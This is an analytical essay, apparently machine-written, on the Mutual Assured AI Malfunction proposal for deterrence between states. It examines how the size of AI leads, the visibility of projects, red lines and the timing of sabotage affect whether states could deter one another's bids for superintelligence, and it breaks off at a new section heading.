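# Mutual sabotage deterrence and the size and visibility of AI leads

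## The sabotage proposal and the terms it uses

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing over advanced AI. Any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that expectation should keep states from trying. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

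Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced mutual sabotage deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published on 5 March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Deterrence is one part of their strategy, along with nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists) and economic and military competitiveness. They present sabotage deterrence largely as a description of how states will behave, and they deny that they advocate attacks. But Varun Krovi, director of the center's advocacy affiliate, called the paper "a call to action" in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Both readings have some support, since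 *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage and also recommends ways to organize the threat of it.

### Superintelligence and two ways to measure a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

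The route from one to the other that most worries strategists is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, distinguishes this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The speed multiplier is how many times faster progress would be during a recursion than at its ordinary pace. The original paper uses a multiplier of ten, which would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

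Nobody knows how much automating AI research would speed up AI progress. In a 2026 report on proposals to slow AI development, the Institute for Progress (IFP) found empirical support for rapid movement toward fully automated AI research, but judged that the resulting acceleration is less well understood. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. He is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, so this forecast is no longer fringe, but it remains unproven.

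A recursion matters to rivals because it can widen the leader's advantage in capability while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose one developer is six months behind another, and on 1 January the leader starts a recursion that runs ten times as fast as ordinary progress. By 1 July the follower, still at the ordinary pace, has reached the leader's January level, while the leader has made sixty months' worth of ordinary progress. If the follower then starts an identical recursion, it will reach the leader's July level on 1 January of the next year, six months after the leader did.

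The time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now, and in this example it stays at six. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's on the same date, counted in months of progress at the ordinary pace, and it grows from six to sixty. In a conflict on 1 July, each side would use the systems it has on that date, so the capability gap is what a rival has to fear. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja draw on this distinction to reply that a few months could be enough if the leader uses them for a recursion.

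A large enough gap might bring a decisive advantage, meaning a superiority that rivals can no longer resist, even with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", where a state outmatches its rivals in every contest short of nuclear war but is still constrained by their nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition of decisive advantage, in which the state can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can also keep that position indefinitely.

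It is doubtful that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear, for instance by locating the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defense that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But governments could fear a decisive advantage without proof that it is possible. Patell and Guest think it may well be impossible, yet still expect that fear of it could push states toward war.

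### What the paper argues against

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against three other responses to the prospect of superintelligence. The most permissive is a hands-off policy, with no restrictions on AI developers, AI chip sales or the open release of models. Its supporters fear that any rule would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues do not regard it as a coherent security policy, because it would leave adversaries and terrorists free to use whatever the companies produce.

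The next option is a voluntary moratorium, under which the major powers would stop development, either at once or when tests reveal hazardous abilities such as advanced hacking. The paper objects that armed forces want exactly those abilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Later proposals for a halt try to meet this objection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a binding agreement with checks on compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja do not reject such agreements, but they doubt that wary rivals would sign one unless each could detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as the way to reach one. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether deterrence or a treaty has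 to come first.

The last approach Hendrycks and colleagues criticize is a government project to monopolize AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would see such a project coming and would not wait for it to finish. A plan to win the race depends on the losers accepting either permanent subordination or the risk that the winner loses control of its AGI.

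### Deterrence, red lines and preventive attack

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as influencing what others do by shaping their perception of risk. It requires a target that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists these conditions to question whether anyone could deter an AI that had escaped human control. MAIM's threats are aimed at governments, which can meet these conditions more easily.

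Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a response that would leave the attacker worse off even if the act succeeded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that treats the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in US policy, gives the examples of sanctions and diplomatic consequences for a state that steals an American model or attacks American AI infrastructure. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good bank vault does with burglary, so it can deter even those who do not fear punishment.

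MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. A government that expects its superintelligence project to fail has little reason to fund it. Hendrycks and Khoja can therefore say that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on attribution (knowing who did it), since sabotage ruins the project whoever is responsible. MAIM's proposers have been less consistent elsewhere. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time the week their paper was released, they wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". That is the language of deterrence by punishment, which requires more of the state making the threat because it must know whom to punish and be willing to do it.

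A red line is a stated or understood threshold whose crossing triggers a response. The paper offers one candidate, the start of an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to a vague word such as "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations, but they deny that a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying where the threshold lies, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States similarly keep a detailed policy largely classified and make its public posture deliberately less specific.

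A preventive attack is made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. In the literature on MAIM, both words mean the same thing, perhaps because a rival close to superintelligence is considered an imminent threat. The distinction has some practical importance, since governments can much more easily justify striking an enemy who is about to attack than one who might be dangerous in two years.

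### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from a dilemma described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including that state. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project however competent its builders are. Safety work by the leader reduces the danger of losing control, but it doesn't reduce the threat that a controlled superintelligence poses to rivals, and may even increase it.

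The proposal concludes from this that states will intervene. In an example published in Time, if Beijing were close to a recursion before the American laboratories, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the leader could prevent this by promising to behave well. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of earning trust deliberately, through public commitments and limits that would damage the leader if broken. They admit that such signals are hardest to believe when one side is certain to obtain overwhelming power, which is the case that matters most. But real governments will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the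 leader is on track to get it and whether it would use it against them, so a modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from war.

Deterrence requires the means to carry out sabotage as well as a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier AI development as easy to find and damage. It requires hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacenters so large and hot that a developer cannot readily hide them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on progress.

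Together, these claims mean that a would-be monopolist must expect someone to stop it. It may then decide not to try, choose a slower and less alarming path, or negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument, including whether governments would notice such a project in time and be willing to strike.

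### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term maiming attack for any action by a state to disable or degrade a rival's AI project. They rank the options by severity, in what strategists call an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage by insiders or hackers who want the damage to look like an ordinary failure. The third is overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, which the victim can recognize as attacks. The fourth is kinetic attacks, or physical strikes on the datacenters, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The last is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

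The lower rungs of the escalation ladder deter by denial, because they make the project fail. The top rung, a threat to unrelated assets, deters by punishment, with all the difficulties that involves between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the ladder to communicate, applying pressure in steps so that a rival who has misread a red line learns of it from a limited attack and can still turn back. If the rival responds by hardening its facilities and refusing to talk, they would take that as confirmation of hostile intent. This seems too quick, because a government that has just suffered sabotage would want to protect itself whatever its intentions were. To limit the damage from a miscalculation, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, in the Center for AI Safety summary, building datacenters away from cities so that an attack on one does not set off a wider war.

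### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Kluth (2026) recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the superpowers in 1953 to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. A secure second strike deters each side from attacking, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this with game theory. The prize needed to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile rises with the damage that retaliation would do, and rises without limit as the chance of disarming the enemy falls toward zero, so waiting is safe. In the model's version of an AGI race, the first side to have a controlled system dominates the other completely. Waiting is no longer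 safe because the loser has no second strike.

MAIM cannot simply copy MAD, because a state could no longer retaliate once a rival had won. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and call the comparison a teaching device. They write that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on preemption. MAIM also has to deter states from building something that nobody has yet, whereas MAD deters them from using weapons that both sides already own.

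MAD and MAIM also place opposite demands on defense. Under MAD, a state adds to stability by hiding its missiles in submarines, because an arsenal that can survive an attack removes the enemy's reason to launch one. Under MAIM, a state that buries or fortifies its datacenters weakens the threat that is meant to restrain it, and the proposal advises against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. It is a lot to ask any government to leave its datacenters exposed in this way. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, recommends that the United States deter sabotage of its AI infrastructure, but under MAIM the threat of that sabotage is what would restrain the United States.

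The last difference is timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after the missiles have landed, but a threat of sabotage works only until the rival's project no longer needs machines that an attacker could reach, or until its systems are strong enough to defend themselves. The response window is the time between the first observable sign of a dangerous project and the point when sabotage can no longer stop it. An attacker has to notice the project, decide and act within that window.

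## What the strategy papers assume about leads, visibility and time

A rival can use the response window only if four conditions hold: it can see the dangerous project, it sees the project early enough to decide and act, the project is still vulnerable when the attack comes, and the leader does not start the standoff so far ahead that rivals can no longer threaten it. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that a large AI project is visible and argue at length that it is easy to damage. They say much less about whether a rival would notice in time and give no figure for the initial gap between competitors, although their strategy depends on both the timing and the gap.

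### What a rival is supposed to see

The claim that rivals can see a project rests mainly on satellite imagery. Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because its desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". In a passage on export controls, they add that satellite images would easily reveal an undeclared datacenter. They give no evidence for either remark, perhaps because they think it obvious that nobody can hide a building of that size.

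But a satellite shows only the building, and MAIM's red line is an intelligence recursion, so a rival has to learn whether the computers inside are running one or answering questions for millions of customers. The paper relies on spies for this and gives reasons why they could find out. A spy could get into most AI companies with only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack. At least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how officials in a hostile country might press a visiting researcher for confidential ideas.

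These are good reasons to expect leaks, but they do not show that a government could tell a recursion from ordinary research. The paper partly concedes this in a table that sorts problems into "tame" ones, which engineers can solve, and "wicked" ones, which have no clear solution. It lists preparing cyberattacks on datacenters as tame, but surveilling a rival's AI projects and deciding which thresholds justify an attack as wicked.

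Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could one day carry out these inspections, reading a facility's code on site and reporting only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. MAIM thus relies on some visibility that they say already exists and some that it would have to create.

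### Whether a rival would see it in time

Hendrycks and colleagues never estimate how much warning a rival would get. They write that a would-be monopolist must assume that "competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which takes for granted that competitors can tell how near completion it is. Their appendix proposes metrics for each part of the strategy. The MAIM metric measures a state's means of attack by counting the critical software flaws it could use to disable a major AI project. No metric covers how soon a state would detect a project it might want to attack.

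The description of the recursion in "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that rivals could have little warning of it. The paper imagines a developer that builds one AI that does research at a hundred times the pace of a human, then makes ten thousand copies of it. It warns that the resulting feedback loop might accelerate beyond human comprehension and oversight. If the project's own staff cannot follow what is happening, foreign spies who read their messages will hardly understand it better.

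David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before any rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. Whether it is depends on how long a government takes to detect the recursion, decide to act and prepare an attack, and they give no figure for that. If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they suggest that states could commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line would give states more time, but it is harder to draw because the stage before a recursion is AI-assisted research, which all the leading companies already do.

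The paper's conclusion describes a much slower recursion, which states could supervise together once tensions have eased, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The appendix explains that it would be slow because people would have to inspect the work to keep the safeguards from falling behind. A rival would then have ample time to object. But this is how Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end. MAIM has to stop a state that is racing in secret, and such a state has much less reason to wait for its own inspectors.

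### Why the project should stay easy to damage

The paper argues hardest that no state can protect a superintelligence project from attack. It begins by noting that nothing can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. The obvious remedy is to build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that this can take three to five times as long as building a standard datacenter, which adds several years. It would also push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars and take money away from the project's AI chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a harder engineering problem than cooling a small installation. If the developer later needed ten times as many chips, refitting the site would be prohibitively difficult.

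Even a finished bunker would remain vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A rival could also sabotage it during the years of construction, or use that time to threaten something else the builder values.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for the figures on time and cost. The delay probably matters more than the money. A government that expected lasting dominance might well pay several hundred billion dollars for it, but it could less easily give up years when its rivals are only months behind. If it kept training above ground while it dug, rivals could still strike those sites. Slow construction also gives rivals years of warning. A company that handed its research over to AI in datacenters it already owned would give them much less warning.

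The argument for MAIM depends on superintelligence needing one enormous computer, or at least very few of them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that developers are learning to spread training over many sites, and that after an attack they could move it elsewhere and rebuild what they lost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that sabotaging the largest datacenters does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. As they do, a developer needs less concentrated computing power to pass the present frontier, and at some point will not need big datacenters for this at all. If they are right, MAIM becomes less effective the longer it holds back the largest projects, because smaller and smaller projects could get around it.

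Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They mention a far future in which AI development needs less computing power or less centralization, and propose AI inspections for that time. Since they mean the standoff to be temporary, datacenters need to stay large and exposed only until states find a way to verify each other's conduct.

A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, goes further. It suggests that states which value their mutual vulnerability might deliberately keep computing power centralized, and that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground datacenter. This is at least consistent, but vulnerability would then depend on every government continuing to choose it rather than on the technology itself.

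### Security that stops terrorists but not spies

MAIM requires AI developers to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists, who might use a stolen model to make weapons, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor their projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat this as a condition of what they call the Threat of Sabotage, a situation much like MAIM in which countries hold back each other's AI development by threatening to interfere with it. They leave open whether the leading projects will have this level of security.

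Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorist groups. This is the middle of the three levels they compare, which range from standard corporate security to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their reasons for not going higher are mostly practical. Shutting out a superpower could take years of extreme focus. American companies would have to part with many of their foreign researchers, who would take their talent abroad, and move everyone else to an isolated site. They add that such measures would raise the risk of escalation under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

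It is hard to see what would keep a developer at the middle level. The same paper advises companies to restrict access to their models to the employees who need it and to set up programs to guard against disloyal insiders. It asks governments to require tests of the companies' defenses and to share with them what security agencies know about adversaries' hacking methods. These measures would all hinder Chinese or Russian spies too.

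Security at AI companies currently seems weak enough for the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an influential five-level security scale, the highest level of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. On their account, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to four or five within a few months. However, they expect a large state-backed project to be much better protected, and it could use a great many AI systems to repair flaws in its own software. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival government would have only missiles left. It might then fire on the wrong datacenter because its opponent had started to hide its work.

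Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that states will run out of sabotage methods that work, as each side tries out its methods and strengthens its defenses. If a state can carry out sabotage only a few times, the threat of it is a poor basis for a standoff that has to last for years.

### Why the leader cannot start too far ahead

MAIM assumes that today's leads are modest. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which makes sense only if none of them is already far behind. If a state were far behind, the leader's AI might have fixed every vulnerability that state could exploit. The state would also have little reason to accept a standoff that kept it behind.

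Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak domestic AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They regard this as a risk of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Even so, a rival that is far behind may have the strongest motive to intervene and the fewest covert ways to do it, which weakens the original paper's claim that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable.

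The original paper's other recommendations could have opposite effects on the size of AI leads. Hendrycks and colleagues advise superpowers to compete over chip production and drones rather than try to be the only state with capable AI. If developers also leave their models open to theft by other superpowers, leads should stay small. But Hendrycks and colleagues also treat computing power as the main driver of AI performance, say the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips and urge Western countries to secure their supply. If they are right about chips, the better the West secures its supply, the harder it becomes to keep the competitors level.

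### The exchange over small leads

Wildeford and Delaney cited the small size of AI leads to dispute the premise that superintelligence brings world domination. They argued that a state can dominate others only if it is far more powerful than everyone else, and they gave three reasons to doubt that such a gap would appear. First, AI might keep advancing without a sudden jump, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when the United States led at a manageable pace and China was only about six months behind. Second, China could steal a model that it could not build. Third, a nuclear power that protected its arsenal from AI-enabled first strikes could still deter a rival with better AI.

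The commenter who defended the paper conceded much of this, arguing that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, whatever level either has reached. If states could be highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout development, they would have less incentive to sabotage one another. The exception is a recursion, which the commenter counts as a bid for dominance because it can turn a small time lead into a large capability gap.

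The comment also reversed the point about theft, saying that stealing a rival's model is arguably itself a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. This fits the original paper, whose example escalation ladder lists model theft under covert sabotage. Theft would work less well during a recursion, though. At ten times the ordinary pace of progress, a stolen model would be ten months of ordinary progress behind after one month. The thief would have to keep stealing or start its own recursion, which would require chips as well as the model.

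Hendrycks and Khoja gave the same answer to the critics in a September 2025 essay. To show that theorists are not the only people who take the prospect of a sudden leap seriously, they quote the heads of two leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed fitting a decade of research into a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a fair point about what governments have reason to fear, but the executives' statements are weaker evidence about what will happen, since both men run companies that gain from high expectations.

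The answer also creates a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford and Delaney that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage only shortly after it begins research at machine speed. They reply to Abecassis that rivals would have months or years to step in. Both claims could be true of the same recursion if "shortly" means several months, and MAIM needs both. If leads were certain to stay small, states would have little reason to attack each other's projects. If a lead became decisive within weeks, they would have a reason to attack but no opportunity. MAIM therefore works only if a recursion is powerful enough to turn a lead of a few months into dominance and slow enough for a rival to stop it first. MAIM's proposers give reasons to think such a recursion is possible, but none that rule out a faster or weaker one.

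A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears domination or, as the comment separately mentions, because it fears the rival will lose control of its AI. The second motive would remain even if Wildeford and Delaney were right about leads, but it may be too weak to sustain MAIM alone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that competition could push officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Officials who accept that chance in their own project seem unlikely to risk a war over the same chance in a rival's.

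### How other strategy papers treat the same assumptions

Barnett and Scher state the timing condition that the original paper leaves out. Countries must be able to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any rival's breakout time, which is the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. They think that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But if a developer could produce a dangerous ability by training an existing model a little further, other countries might get no early warning. And once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited computing power.

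Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, or by deleting their most capable systems, although deletion would be hard to verify. Countries could also agree early on to keep datacenters out of bunkers and submarines and to track the location of all AI chips. With enough of these changes, the standoff would come close to the negotiated halt that Barnett and Scher prefer. They rate the danger of war under the Threat of Sabotage as high. While the original paper presents MAIM as the default, they are considerably uncertain whether such a regime is likely or how stable it would be.

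Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concentrate on the size of the lead. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, people who favor a race seem to imagine that reaching a certain level gives a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue it is at least as plausible that no single step does this, and that a decisive advantage requires a state to be at level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15. They give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, so that advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can train their own models on the leader's output. A follower that is falling behind can also resort to theft or sabotage.

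*Against racing to AGI* treats sabotage as one reason to expect small leads, while *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the prospect of a large lead as the reason for sabotage. Both accounts can hold if the threat of sabotage deters the leader from pulling far ahead. The danger is that a government sees leads staying small, decides it has nothing to fear, and lets its preparations for sabotage lapse.

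Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two states to show how smaller leads affect the incentive to race. On the view they oppose, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 4 and the other state gets 0. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is hard to achieve.

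They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs it is still weakly dominant. A state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0). Doubts about leads can therefore weaken the case for racing, but on these numbers they don't make restraint the better choice by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look mainly to international cooperation for that. They allow that deterrence could help for a time, provided the main powers already believe their projects would be attacked.

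Some work published in 2026 revises the assumptions behind MAIM. Felix Choussat's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* came out in August in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. It proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, so that each could trust the other to keep to a slowdown. Rivals would then no longer have to rely on satellites and spies, but they would need an agreement first. Patell and Guest relax the assumption about leads. They expect fear of a decisive advantage to be enough to push states toward war. If they are right, evidence that the leader is only months ahead might do little to calm a rival that expects a recursion.

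## Tests from deterrence theory and models of preventive war

Fear of a rival's AI lead might make states hold back, as MAIM's proposers hope, or it might make one of them attack. Deterrence theory describes what a threat needs to produce restraint, and formal models of preventive war show when the same fear leads to an attack. In both, the outcome depends heavily on how well the threatening state can see what its rival is doing.

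### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) appeared five weeks after "Superintelligence Strategy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and it does not object in principle to threats of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, wrote in Time in 2023 that the parties to such a halt should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter from the air. MIRI's complaint is that MAIM is unlikely to deter anyone for long. The essay draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, and sets out seven conditions:

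1. The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can tell when the target crosses it.
3. The threatening state can make clear where the line is.
4. The target believes that the threatening state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that the threatening state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain.
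7. The target takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

Under MAIM, the United States and China each threaten the other, so the conditions have to hold in both directions. MIRI considers the red line the main weakness.

### A red line that states can approach by degrees

MAIM's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion. A state that waits for one to begin is reacting almost as late as possible, and MIRI doubts that any government could monitor closely enough or respond fast enough. A permitted activity, such as letting AI write software unaided, is very close to a project that could produce a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

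The recursion may also have no single starting point. Strategists call an advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response "salami slicing". Suppose AI does 40% of the research at a leading company this year, 60% next year and 80% the year after. A rival government that did nothing at 60% will find it hard to explain why 80% calls for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection, and contrast this gradual progress with a nuclear launch, which nobody could mistake for a small step.

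Moving the red line to an earlier stage creates other difficulties for the first three conditions. A company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also get a system that is better at AI research, so an early line would have to cover much ordinary commercial work. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also keep improving a model after its main training, in ways that tests during that training would not have revealed. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers' staff believe.

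Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. They cite the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and the law, which constrains people effectively with undefined words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, one of the few fields that avoids such words, particularly fragile. They expect states to begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks.

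This answers the third condition well and the second less well. The United States does not specify how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but it would know if its power grid had collapsed. Similarly, a judge deciding what was reasonable can first find out what happened. A state that threatens to respond to a recursion may not know whether one has occurred, and talks about where the line lies would not help it find out. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this the central objection to MAIM.

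MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, which rivals could monitor more easily and stop more reliably. But everyone would then wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI, and a government that does not yet fear superintelligence has little reason to accept that delay.

### Threatening sabotage to get inspections

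MIRI objects that the plan to demand inspections under threat of sabotage is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the red line, but it can get them only by threatening to sabotage a rival that has crossed it. The rival can refuse inspections without much fear if it knows that the state cannot detect a crossing.

The only way out MIRI sees is to threaten something visible instead, such as harmless AI projects or property unconnected with AI. It knows of no precedent for using such threats to obtain inspections. States have good reason to resist blackmail, and anything they disclosed under it would need careful checking. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the circularity directly, but they describe a sequence that might avoid it. Governments would start with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out alone, then add verification as their rivals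 came to prefer it to an unrestrained race.

In a model by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), one nation wants a nuclear bomb and its enemy wants to prevent this. The enemy can demand, without proof of a bomb, that the nation open its facilities, or it can launch a pinpoint strike if its imperfect intelligence indicates that a bomb is present or imminent. The nation has reason to comply with the demand because the enemy might strike on suspicion. But it also has private reasons to avoid inspection, and the enemy does not know whether these are strong or weak. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a bomb, since a nation without one may refuse because it has other things to hide.

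A state would probably have to give up a lot to accept AI inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets. An innocent government could easily refuse that, so Hendrycks and Khoja put too much weight on refusal as a sign of hostile intent. The threat of attack can therefore produce inspections only if the state making it is prepared to attack some rivals that have done nothing wrong.

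### Sabotage that delays a project without stopping it

The fourth and sixth conditions concern what sabotage could achieve. Deterrence by denial needs the target to expect failure, but MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only slow the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice tampering early, and they can return to the last version saved before it. A computer worm that destroys hardware would have to spread through many machines of different makes under different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed. Even Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. Missiles and drones also have difficulty reaching enough of the hardware, and nobody could disguise such an attack as an accident.

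Delay still helps a rival that is only slightly behind. A rival six months behind would catch up if it delayed the leader by six months before any recursion began. But the leader could delay the rival in return, and neither would have abandoned its project. MIRI argues that the prospect of arriving later will not discourage a determined state when the prize is as large as permanent dominance. The threatening state would then have to add punishment by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater danger of general war.

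RAND published a similar objection eight days after "Superintelligence Strategy" came out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses the project, while a state that ignores the threat loses the same thing at worst and might still succeed. If sabotage fails three times in ten, for example, a state that carries on has a 30% chance of superintelligence, compared with none if it stops.

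The strength of this objection depends on where the red line lies. If the line prohibits only a recursion, a state that obeys keeps its datacenters, its ordinary AI research and the income from both, while a state that disobeys may lose all of them. A state then clearly loses less by obeying. If the line has to prohibit most frontier development, as MIRI expects, a state loses nearly as much by obeying as by being sabotaged.

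Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. It would also have reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, so it might pursue superintelligence by a slower and less risky route. They also do not expect any state, in practice, to carry on at all costs against such a response. Their first point is plausible, but it defends a more modest claim than the one in "Superintelligence Strategy". A threat that only slows a project and makes it more expensive has not deterred it, and the state making the threat still has to decide what to do when the project nears completion.

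### Whether anyone would dare to attack

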